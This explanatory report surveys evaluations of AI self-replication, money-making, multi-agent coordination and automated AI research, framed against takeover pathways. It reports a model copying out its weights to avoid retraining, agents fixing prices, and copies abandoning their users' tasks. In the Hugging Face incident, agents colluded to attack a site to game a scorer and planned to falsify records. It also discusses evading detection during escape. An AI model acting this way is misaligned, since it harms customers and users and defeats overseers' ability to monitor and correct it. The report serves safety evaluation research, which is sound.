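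Outside experts made similar points. In Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive security, compared the test environments to "soft jelly" and said the results might look far less scary in a company with even moderate monitoring. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, experts objected that moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored network would create a lot of suspicious traffic. The larger Qwen model takes up about 119 gigabytes. The traffic objection is stronger for ordinary offices than for AI companies and data centres, where people routinely move files of this size.

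### Running on other people's computers

An AI system that runs on hijacked computers can skip some of RepliBench's tasks, because it doesn't need to pay for hosting or have a bank account. *Import AI 467* (Clark, 2026) reports that researchers from the University of Toronto, the Vector Institute, the University of Cambridge and the company ServiceNow built a prototype worm (a program that spreads from machine to machine) that uses AI models to choose its attacks. The worm runs these models on the computers it has already broken into.

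A self-replicating AI would still need machines that can run a capable model. In a study for Anthropic, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) examined how cheap those machines could be. They divided a version of Google's Gemma 4 with 26 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) among 15 Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each. None of the boxes had enough memory to hold the model alone. Together they ran it at 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) per second, according to the blogger Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*. That is about 34,000 tokens a day, so a task that a data centre finishes in minutes could take days.

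In a separate experiment, the researchers placed an AI worm on one machine in a simulated network of eight Android devices and instructed it to spread to the others and set up a working model on each. Of the open-weight models they tried, only GLM-5.2, a larger model from the Chinese company Z.ai, completed every step. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reports that it reached all eight machines in four of five trials. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them.

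The model that ran on the TV boxes was not the one that spread, so the two results don't show that one model can do both. Zhou and Freeman forecast that small models would match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they continued to improve at their historical rate. This forecast mainly concerns test scores, since a small model that matched GLM-5.2 on a simplified network might still fail on a real one.

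Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, rejected the claim that models can spread in this way. He pointed out that the researchers' own software launched the agents, that the instructions told them to spread, and that the target machines required no login. The first two objections matter less for a capability test, since evaluators normally tell a model what to do. The third is more serious because many real devices would require a login. Anthropic treats the results as an upper bound for this reason, and Saxton quotes its acknowledgment that it does not yet have "a full rogue replicator".

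When small models left notes for later copies, their success rate at the setup task rose from 45 percent in the first generation to as much as 84 percent in later ones. Because later copies can learn from earlier ones without any change to their weights, a failure rate measured on a fresh model may overstate how often a growing population would fail.

### Can AI systems earn enough?

An AI system that rents its computers needs income. The best-known tests of whether a model can run a business come from Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI agents. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson gave agents a simulated vending machine and $500, and charged them $2 a day. The agents had to find suppliers, order stock and set prices. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with an average of about $2,200 in cash and stock, compared with $844 for a human in a single attempt.

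Results varied widely around the average. Every model had some runs that went badly wrong, often because the agent misread a delivery date and never recovered. In one run, Claude decided to close the business, found that the daily fee was still leaving its account, and tried to report this to the FBI as a crime. An escaped system with no one to correct it would have to avoid such breakdowns for months.

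In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic and Andon Labs had a Claude model run a small, real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month, and it lost money. The model sold metal cubes for less than they had cost, gave discounts to almost anyone who asked, and for a while told customers to send payments to an account that did not exist. It also passed up an offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost $15. In a second phase, described in December 2025, newer models with better tools mostly avoided selling at a loss, although employees could still talk them into bad ideas.

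Scores in the simulation also improved. In a later version, *Vending-Bench 2*, agents start with $500 and run the business for a simulated year. Claude Opus 4.6 reached an average of about $8,000 in February 2026. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could make around $63,000.

Takeover pathways assume much larger incomes. Air and colleagues put the rental price of a single A100, an older AI chip that can run the smaller Qwen models, at $1 to $2 an hour, or about $8,800 to $17,500 a year. A profit of $7,500 would not quite pay for one chip for a year. In Clymer's scenario, the escaped copy earns enough to run the equivalent of 10,000 advanced chips. At the $2.50 to $4 an hour that Air and colleagues' figures imply for the newer H100, this would cost roughly $220 million to $350 million a year. The lower figure equals the annual profits of about 29,000 such vending machines.

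That comparison does not rule out Clymer's scenario, because demand in the vending machine simulation limits how much even a very good agent can earn. A system that sold software or committed fraud would face different limits, and one that stole computing power would need less money. The tests are better evidence about whether an agent can pursue a goal consistently for a long time than about how much money it could make.

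They also supply most of what a business needs. In *Project Vend*, people provided the premises, the payment account and the customers, and restocked the shelves. This support is realistic for an AI system that a company uses, but much less so for one that has escaped.

Outside the tests, people are increasingly giving AI systems this kind of financial access. AISI studied more than 1,000 publicly listed tools that connect AI systems to financial services. Between December 2024 and July 2025, a growing share of the new tools let the system carry out transactions such as transfers and trades, rather than only read or analyse data. As this access spreads, a low score at opening accounts becomes weaker evidence that a system could not obtain money.

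### Identity checks, time and opponents

Evaluators cannot legally or ethically test several of the most important steps for real, such as sending a forged passport to a bank, defrauding strangers or releasing a self-copying program onto the internet. RepliBench therefore uses simulated versions of payment processors and cloud providers where possible.

A simulation can overstate or understate what a model could do in the real world. AISI describes its identity check as simple, so a model that fails it would probably fail a stricter one too. Passing it would be much weaker evidence that the model could fool a real bank, which may also compare documents with official records or ask for a live video. The direction of the error is harder to predict with simulated victims. Real people may be more suspicious than a model playing a person, but a real fraudster can approach thousands of them and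 needs only a few to believe the story.

The tests also cover less time than the *Rogue Replication Timeline*, in which escaped systems operate for more than a year while governments, companies and rival criminals respond. The copying chain across three continents ended in less than three hours because Air and colleagues stopped it. *Project Vend* initially ran for about a month, and *Vending-Bench 2* simulates a year in a single run.

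Growth over such a period depends on more than the success rate of a single attempt. A population of copies grows if each copy produces, on average, more than one successor before somebody removes it. If n is the number of attempts a copy makes in its lifetime and p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, the average number of successors is

R = n × p

If each attempt succeeds 6 percent of the time, the rate for the third copy in Air and colleagues' controlled runs, a copy needs at least 17 attempts to produce more than one new copy on average. They report that each replication takes 30 to 60 minutes. If failed attempts take about as long, 17 attempts would take 8.5 to 17 hours. They also cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intrusion. On these figures, a 6 percent success rate could be enough for the number of copies to grow before a typical company detects the intrusion.

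But p would be much lower outside the test. It is the chance of success against a known, undefended machine with the right chips, and a copy in the real world would first have to find such a machine. If only one in a hundred of the machines it tried were suitable, p would drop to 0.06 percent and the copy would need about 1,700 attempts. No published test in this group measures the fraction of machines that are suitable, so nobody can use these results to calculate whether a population of copies would grow or die out.

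Zhou and Freeman expect a replicator on household devices to double every few days. If it doubled every three days with nobody interfering, a single copy would become a million in about 60 days. Defenders who removed just over a fifth of the copies each day would stop the growth. The outcome depends heavily on how fast people respond, which a test without defenders doesn't measure.

The most serious gap in tests of persistence is the lack of opponents. RepliBench includes fixed security measures around model weights, and its persistence tasks require a model to build something that meets a specification. Neither RepliBench nor the Palisade study has a team of defenders who notice the copies, work out how they behave and try to remove them. AI Security Institute researchers are developing simulated company environments with realistic security, but they describe complete tests under such conditions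 as a significant challenge. An exercise with human defenders could at least measure how long it takes to remove the last copy, though only on a network small enough for evaluators to build.

Capability tests also don't measure whether a model would try to do any of this. Air and colleagues cite one study in which more than half of the models tested attempted to replicate when they had access to suitable computers and were under pressure. In another, Claude 3 Opus tried to copy out its weights in 35 to 80 percent of trials after training on documents which said that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests, compared with 0.5 percent in the comparison condition. However, AISI had found no spontaneous attempts in its own tests by December 2025. The behaviour seems to depend strongly on the situation, so a model that never attempts to replicate in an ordinary test might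 still do so elsewhere.

### Does ruling out replication rule out direct danger?

If so few pathways require self-replication, evaluators need another reason to test for it. A participant in an online forum for AI safety researchers offered one, arguing that showing a model could not replicate, acquire resources and adapt was a fairly natural way to "mostly rule out relatively direct danger". The participant agreed that replication was not a compelling threat by itself, but argued that a model with this ability would need only moderate skill at improving itself, or at training successors, before the situation looked frightening. The participant added that there are so many ways to improve an AI system that tests could hardly rule them all out.

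A sceptic accepted that failing the tests excludes most danger, but thought this was because the bar is so low. Most people could carry out the tasks involved in renting computers, whereas the more plausible routes to catastrophe involve hacking at or above the level of an expert. There would then be a long period in which models could replicate and were still far from able to take over. (The sceptic later conceded that replication probably takes a decent software engineer.)

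The sceptic also argued that escaped systems would fall behind, because they would have to improve as fast as the leading AI companies with far less computing power. One participant's calculation assumed that just running a future model would take about 20 servers with eight advanced chips each. At the H100 prices above, that would cost at least $3.5 million a year, before any spending on research. The more work the escaped systems did, the easier they would be to detect. It is also easier to stop criminals from paying for large amounts of computing power than to prevent crime.

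The first participant replied that the companies might not keep developing AI so quickly. If they agreed to slow down because AI had become too dangerous, escaped systems would not be bound by the agreement and could catch up. The sceptic answered that a world able to organise such a slowdown could probably also restrict the escaped systems. The first participant thought this might be considerably harder, and guessed that powerful escaped systems could make a serious attempt at a slowdown 20 percent less likely to work.

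Another defender of the tests claimed more narrowly that escaped AI systems of roughly human ability might be difficult to shut down completely, even if the world tried. This defender did not expect them to obtain 5 percent of the world's AI chips, and conceded that replication skills alone would not create a risk of takeover or allow significant damage. For that, the systems would probably need significant further capabilities, many more resources, or positions people had already given them, such as in the military. The defender also rejected the idea that fairly unintelligent agents causing a disaster by replicating should be a main concern.

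When the first participant pointed out that a model could do serious harm with the access its own developer gives it, the defender agreed and limited the argument to systems operating independently. This concession fits the *Rogue Replication Timeline*, in which the escaped copies do not take over by themselves.

The disagreement is partly about what a failed test is evidence for. The argument from a low bar assumes that abilities develop together, so that a model too weak to replicate is also too weak for anything worse. It does not depend on replication being a required step. The assumption was reasonable for the models of 2023, which failed at nearly everything. It is less reliable for a model that fails RepliBench because it draws an unconvincing identity card, since the same model might be an excellent hacker or AI researcher.

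Companies have reduced the role of these tests in their policies. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic at first required stronger safeguards for a model that could replicate autonomously, downgraded this threshold to a checkpoint in 2024 and dropped it from the relevant list in 2026. OpenAI no longer bases its release decisions on this ability. Over roughly the same period, scores on the tests rose from almost zero to well over 50%.

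With this rise, developers have less and less evidence of inability to cite. They could still use the narrower defence from the forum exchange, that a model which clearly could not manage the security operation needed to avoid an easy shutdown would pose little threat as an independent agent. To apply it to current models, they would need tests of persistence against active defenders, which neither RepliBench nor the newer copying experiments provide.

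## Coordination among AI systems

A million copies of an AI system are not much more dangerous than one if they keep undoing each other's work. Coordination means that several AI systems adjust their actions to one another and achieve something together as a result. They may exchange messages, follow a plan that one of them made, or simply watch what the others do. The term covers four situations, and each needs a different test:

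| Situation | Example | What a test has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of one model share a task that people gave them | A company has 50 copies write one program | Compare the team with copies working separately, at the same total cost |
| Copies find each other unprompted | Agents with separate tasks discover a shared folder and start leaving notes | Run many agents at once, leave a channel open without mentioning it, and count how many use it |
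| Different models cooperate | Two companies' purchasing agents agree on a plan | Mix models from different developers |
| AI systems collude against the people in charge | A monitoring model covers up for the model it watches | Give the systems a reason to deceive their overseers, and see whether any of them reports the others |

How well AI systems work together on an assigned task depends mainly on their capability. When nobody has asked them to cooperate, propensity matters too, because systems that could organise themselves may never try. The two situations can overlap, for instance when copies find each other and then agree to hide something from their developer. Testing combinations of different models also takes much more work, because ten models form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, and a result for one combination may not hold for another.

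### Why takeover pathways need it

Karnofsky's argument from the number of copies fails if the copies cannot act as a group. Clymer's scenario, Hubinger's sabotage pathway and *AI 2027* also require AI systems to coordinate, and in *AI 2027* even rival countries' systems do so.

Collusion would also weaken a common safeguard. Companies use AI models to monitor other AI models, which doesn't work if the monitor colludes with the model it is watching. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an August 2026 post for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson recommends that the monitor always be a different model from the one it monitors, ideally from a different family.

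Somebody usually reveals a large conspiracy, but copies of one AI model might keep one secret because their choices are far from independent. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 18 of 30 agents building a game gave their branch of the code exactly the same name. If each of 700 agents had an independent 1 percent chance of alerting a human, the chance that none of them did would be below 0.1 percent (0.99 to the 700th power). But if a typical copy would stay silent, hundreds might stay silent together.

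But similarity does not make copies cooperative. Anthropic also had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do badly if both betray. Although the agents could talk to each other, they all started betraying each other at the same time, which lowered their scores.

### Tests of groups

Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, distinguished three ways in which groups of AI systems can fail. In miscoordination, systems with compatible goals fail to work together. In conflict, the systems' goals clash. In collusion, systems cooperate when people do not want them to. They also warned that groups could develop "dangerous capabilities or goals that cannot be ascribed to any individual". A group that cannot avoid miscoordination and conflict will probably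 fail at a takeover.

Most evaluators still test one agent at a time, as in METR's 12-task suite, RepliBench and most of the evaluations in Bouke's audit. Anderson found only two sets of multi-agent evaluations in system cards, the documents that developers publish about new models. One consisted of basic capability tests for Claude Opus 5, and the other was Vending-Bench Arena, in which models run competing businesses.

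Evaluators cannot work out a group's ability from single-agent scores. Google Research's *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* compares five arrangements of agents and reports that a team can do significantly better or worse than one agent, depending on the arrangement.

In one Anthropic experiment, 45 agents looked for security flaws in 15 open-source projects, with a shared forum where they could coordinate and review each other's findings. Using Claude Mythos Preview, the team found 266 flaws with 27 million tokens, or about ten per million. Agents working separately on assigned parts of the code found 21 with 6.5 million tokens, or about three per million. But the team could search anywhere, and roughly half the flaws it found were outside the assigned parts. Within those parts, Anthropic judged the two methods comparable. Much of the team's advantage may therefore have come from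 its freedom to choose where to look.

Searching for flaws suits a team because one agent's mistake does not spoil another's work. Writing a large program together is harder. Anthropic gave groups of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game, and all the games were bad. In groups of 80, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code, respectively, but few were merged. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents avoided this problem mostly by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both worked on shared code and got most of their changes merged.

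Most groups also made poor use of what their members knew. Anthropic gave four agents facts about a decision, such as whom to hire. The facts shared by all four pointed to the wrong option, while those known to only one agent pointed to the right one. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. After a discussion, groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85 percent of the time, and groups of other models only 17 to 36 percent. With 400 discussions per model, this gap is far too large to be chance, so this obstacle to coordination may already be disappearing.

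Another experiment bears on the hope that rival AI systems would keep one another in check. Three copies of a model each had instructions to translate the same program into a different programming language, and none knew about the others at first. They soon began to sabotage each other. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, but Mythos 5 copies reached a truce in 98 percent of 120 runs. Agents that made peace often asked a human to step in. In several Mythos 5 runs, however, the copies settled the conflict with a contest they designed, and the losers abandoned the tasks their users had given them.

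Tests of collusion are mostly about prices. Anthropic had three to eight agents compete as sellers, each trying to maximise its own profit. Agents with a private channel had agreed on minimum prices by the third round, while those without one matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public list.

According to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 simulations, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. With so few runs, a gap at least this large would appear about one time in ten even if both models were equally likely to collude. In a contest among models from two developers, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices.

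Training seems to affect whether models form cartels and lie. Anderson reports that Anthropic traced both behaviours in Vending-Bench Arena to training for business tasks and for resistance to hostile agents. Both disappeared from that test when Anthropic left out this training for Opus 4.8, although the model still formed cartels in some of Andon Labs' other simulations.

Price-fixing by AI agents harms customers, but the people who run the agents may profit from it, so it is weak evidence about whether AI systems would collude against their own developer or operator.

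Outside simulations, Shwartz, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2026) studied agents with email accounts, chat access and lasting memory in a live laboratory environment. Twenty researchers interacted with them for two weeks, sometimes as adversaries. An exploratory study like this can reveal failures in communication among several parties, but it can't show how common they are.

### Teamwork on Fermat's Last Theorem

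Teams of agents have achieved much more when people chose a suitable task and organised the work. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes how 16 agents wrote a 100,000-line program for about $20,000. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which dozens of Claude agents had written in 11 days using 29,500 intermediate theorems.

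Several early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The project succeeded after Anthropic switched to Prove2Me, a platform that Tianyi Peng and collaborators at Columbia University had designed. Prove2Me keeps a graph of the statements in a proof, which the agents used to decide what to prove next. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia lab whose members helped build the platform, credits it with making the proof possible. Peng also gave occasional instructions about priorities. Much of the agents' coordination therefore depended on a platform and instructions that people supplied.

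*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a second run two months later, with 1,000 agents and a newer model, but without Prove2Me or a researcher to steer them. The agents used an ordinary shared database to claim tasks and share notes. They finished in 28.7 hours and used a third as many output tokens as the first team. But they had an easier starting point. Anthropic gave them 60 statements to prove and 47 smaller results from the first proof, and appointed one agent as leader and the other 999 as helpers.

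The two runs are strong evidence that copies of a model can divide up a very large task. But mathematics makes this unusually easy, because the proof is in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step, so an agent can build on another's result without judging whether it is correct. A group attempting a takeover would have no such check on most of its work, and people might be trying to stop it. The runs also provide no evidence about whether agents would cooperate without being asked, because Anthropic had asked them to.

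### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents cooperated on a large scale without being asked to. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 of them communicated anyway, sending more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

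Many of the agents were looking for a way to cheat on tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. An AI-assisted analysis of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time found this motive in 97 and a wish to help other agents in 21.

The incident is better evidence than the Fermat project that agents can organise themselves, because no human had given them leaders or a platform for working together. They assigned each other work, with one agent handing out hundreds of assignments, and developed rules for when to wait for others' approval. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with much more time. But the agents sometimes ignored their own rules and came into conflict, and by 13 July they had not found a general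 way to fool the scorer.

Of the 533 agents that had been in the group for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90 percent quickly joined in. Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others.

The 90 percent figure does not apply to agents in general. The 1,200 were a small share of those OpenAI had launched, and Anderson points out that an agent was unlikely to discover the group unless it was already exploring ways to cheat. He also notes that there is no evidence so far that any agent tried to report or stop the others. This fits the worry that copies of a model would stay silent together, though agents already willing to cheat may have been less likely to report anyone.

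About 95 percent of the agents were copies of one internal research model and 5 percent were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the incident mostly involved copies finding each other, with some cooperation between different models from the same company. The agents colluded against their developer's rules, but they were not seeking lasting control. When they planned to falsify records of their actions, the reasoning Wijk and colleagues saw was always about fooling the automated scorer, not people.

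Unrequested coordination is not limited to OpenAI's models. According to Anderson, the UK's AI Security Institute found that copies of Claude Mythos 5 had coordinated across separate test runs through public code repositories.

The cause remains uncertain. OpenAI believes that training agents to work under the direction of another agent made them more willing to defer to each other. If so, developers may be creating this tendency while teaching the teamwork that makes agents useful. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training, or whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances. They also relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to read most of the very long records, and they could not rule out that it misled them. The incident is not a fair test of monitoring either, because OpenAI had switched off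 monitoring systems for these evaluations.

The scale of the incident also shows that small tests can miss rare behavior. A single agent set up the main channel. Suppose that each agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing this. At least one agent would do it in less than 1 percent of tests with 80 agents, but in about 86 percent of tests with 20,000 (1 − 0.9999^20,000). Evaluators could instead plant a conversation among agents and measure how many newcomers join, but they would then have to estimate separately how often such a conversation would start by itself.

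### Is there a threshold for coordination?

The best-known safety frameworks do not appear to set a threshold for coordination among AI systems. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* does not list coordination as a capability it tracks or is still researching. The EU's Code of Practice mentions collusion but leaves companies to define the levels of risk.

After the summer's incidents, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty about how models behave in cybersecurity evaluations, not to a score on a coordination test.

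Thresholds for hacking or AI research could catch a dangerous group indirectly, but only if evaluators test groups as well as single agents. A threshold for coordination itself would have to specify how many agents take part and what help they receive. For example, the Fermat agents finished their proof within 11 days once they had Prove2Me, but a test without Prove2Me would have made them look incapable of it.

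## Automated AI research and hacking

AI research and hacking probably receive more testing than any other capabilities in the takeover pathways. OpenAI measures both before every major release, METR has made testing for AI research ability a main focus, and AISI keeps building harder networks to test hacking. The pathways alone would not explain this emphasis, because seven of the nine compared earlier require planning and six require deception, but only four require AI research and one requires hacking.

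Ease of testing explains much of the difference. Agents do this work on computers, so evaluators can easily run many attempts and score the results automatically. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives a similar reason for METR's focus on software engineering, where success criteria are clear and agents can check their own work. A test of whether a model could deceive its overseers for a year would have neither advantage. AI companies also sell models that program and find security flaws, so they would measure many of these skills even if nobody feared a takeover.

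The takeover pathways do give a strong reason to test whether models can automate AI research, but the case for testing their hacking ability depends more on what people might do with them.

### How faster research leads to other dangers

Automating AI research could compress many years of progress at the current rate into months, as METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* describes. This is why it matters, even though AI research harms nobody directly. Suppose that at today's pace, models would learn to deceive their overseers reliably two years after they learned to do AI research. If progress became ten times faster, the gap would shrink to about ten weeks. A company that tested its models every three months might then find neither ability in one round and both in the next.

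In a pathway like Bostrom's, the acceleration also has to sustain itself. In a simple model, this depends on how many times more research each doubling in the quality of AI software requires than the one before. If that ratio is d, and each doubling also doubles the amount of research AI systems do per month, then each doubling takes d/2 times as long as the last.

If the first doubling takes six months and d is 1.5, the next two take 4.5 and about 3.4 months, and the whole series takes less than two years, however many doublings it has. If d is 3, they take 9 and 13.5 months, and progress slows. Real research would hit other limits, such as the supply of chips for experiments, but arguments about an "intelligence explosion" driven by software alone depend mainly on which case holds.

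Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, considers one reason for doubt, which is that some new algorithms help mainly in large training runs. In his made-up example, a technique makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient and a run with 100,000 times as much computation 4 times as efficient. Some past progress may therefore have depended on a growing supply of chips, which software research alone would not provide. Davidson thinks the effect is probably small, given his guess about how companies measure algorithmic progress, and he asks them to publish the data needed to check. Testing a model cannot measure d, because d depends on how hard the remaining research is.

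### Tests of research skill

METR's RE-Bench, published in November 2024, compares agents with human experts on seven open-ended problems in machine learning engineering. The experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each. With two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. The experts gained more from extra time. They were narrowly ahead with eight hours and scored twice as high as the best agents with 32 hours, spread over several attempts.

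OpenAI's PaperBench, from April 2025, tests whether agents can replicate 20 machine learning papers without using the original authors' code. It divides the work into 8,316 separately graded requirements. The best agent in the main comparison, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21 percent. Replication is a useful test of engineering skill, but it doesn't test whether agents can choose ideas that will succeed, because the papers' authors had already done that.

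METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon, which put many such tasks on a single scale. METR initially found that horizons doubled about every seven months, or roughly 3.3-fold growth per year. After an update in January 2026, the forum post *METR Time Horizons* put the doubling time for recent models at about 3.5 months, or roughly tenfold growth per year.

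These tests soon became too easy for models. A test is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer distinguish between them. In late 2025, Anthropic reported that all its tests of AI research were close to saturation. METR's update had more than doubled the number of tasks that take humans at least eight hours, from 14 to 31, but five months later METR still could not get a robust horizon estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also becoming harder to measure.

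Once a model saturates a test, the test no longer provides evidence that the model can't do the research, but a high score doesn't prove that it can. METR's *Notes*, a collection of its rougher research updates, includes a March 2026 finding that maintainers would reject roughly half of the agent solutions that had passed a popular programming test. One harder test required Claude Mythos Preview to rediscover an unpublished machine learning result. The model tested hypotheses and fixed errors competently but missed the final insight. The test understates the model's ability because it allowed little time, but it may also overstate it because the task may have been unusually easy to verify.

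### Asking staff and counting code

As their tests saturated, companies began asking employees how much AI was helping them. In late 2025, the Anthropic employees who used AI most gave a median estimate that it had about doubled their output, and a mean estimate that it had more than tripled it.

Such estimates can be badly wrong. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 survey, METR cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers. In a 2025 trial, METR had 16 experienced programmers do 246 tasks, some with AI tools and some without. The programmers thought the tools had made them about 20 percent faster, but they took 19 percent longer when they used them. AI tools have improved greatly since then, so the slowdown is out of date, but the gap between the speedup the programmers believed in and the slowdown METR measured is still a reason to distrust surveys.

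Code output can be measured without asking people for their opinions. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as before AI. Thomas Kwa of METR argued that, under standard economic assumptions, this meant coding agents alone made individual researchers more than twice as productive. Some of his colleagues disagreed.

The disagreement is partly about bottlenecks. Suppose a researcher used to spend half the day coding and half on work that AI can't do, and every result needs both in fixed proportions. Even if coding became instant, the researcher could only double the other work, and so would use only twice as much code. An eightfold increase in code would then mean that much of the extra code added little to research. One reader described a similar case at work, where a team could try many more product ideas but found good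 ones about as often as before.

### Measures of overall progress

METR has since tried to measure the pace of a company's AI progress directly. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data. The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmark scores into one number.

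METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable analyses gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9. With models from all developers included, the figure was 1.4. METR suggested that this figure may be lower because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do.

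METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, AI would account for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, enough by itself to raise the pace to about 1.7 times. The guess is very uncertain, but Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR also found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

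Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold information that could help competitors. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump with Claude Mythos and no lasting change of pace. Adding the latest unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, which counts against that reading.

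Small differences near a factor of two affected what Anthropic told the public. The public version of a document it released in August said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version called it plausible that the overall factor exceeded two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

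The choice of tests can affect whether an acceleration shows up. Epoch AI looked for an acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models and found none on one of its four metrics. That metric allows models no external tools and only five attempts to submit working code, a setup that developers had not focused on in training.

### OpenAI's pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI published a measure that depends less on the choice of tasks. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen:

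log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ log p(i)

Here N is the number of tokens in the text, and p(i) is the probability the model gave to the actual token at position i. Lower perplexity is better, and a model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2.

OpenAI released results for 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of its own code. In the METR analysis *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 per year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 per year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown instead.

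This does not mean that AI research became seven times faster. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of mostly human research at once, with plenty of new computing power. On this account, the slow period made the next few months look exceptional. This explanation is plausible, and the published losses alone cannot rule it out.

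Pretraining loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn by trial and error to solve problems. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Ivanov estimated in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* that among open-weight reasoning models, capability at a given perplexity rose about 52 percent as fast as the best models improved overall (95 percent interval, 35 to 75 percent). If closed models behave the same way, a large part of progress would continue even if pretraining loss stopped falling.

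The general indexes do not show the same break. In a research note on 5 December, METR hypothesised that this is because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) summarises the note.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants companies to use perplexity when they agree on limits to the pace of development. In reply, Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool but saw drawbacks in using it as a limit, including an incentive for companies to rely more on reinforcement learning. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) adds that models divide text into tokens differently, which makes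 companies hard to compare.

### Which measure the pathway needs

The pathway depends on how much AI raises the overall rate of AI progress, and on whether that effect keeps growing. None of the measures gives this quantity directly:

| Measure | What it tracks | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Research-engineering tasks, paper replication | Skill on bounded, well-defined work | Choosing ideas; the effect on a whole company |
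| Time horizon | The length of tasks a model can complete | How much faster research becomes |
| Staff surveys | What people believe about their own productivity | Errors in those beliefs; bottlenecks elsewhere |
| Amount of code | One input to research | Whether the code was worth writing |
| Capability index over time | Progress on benchmarks | AI's share of the credit; skills outside the benchmarks |
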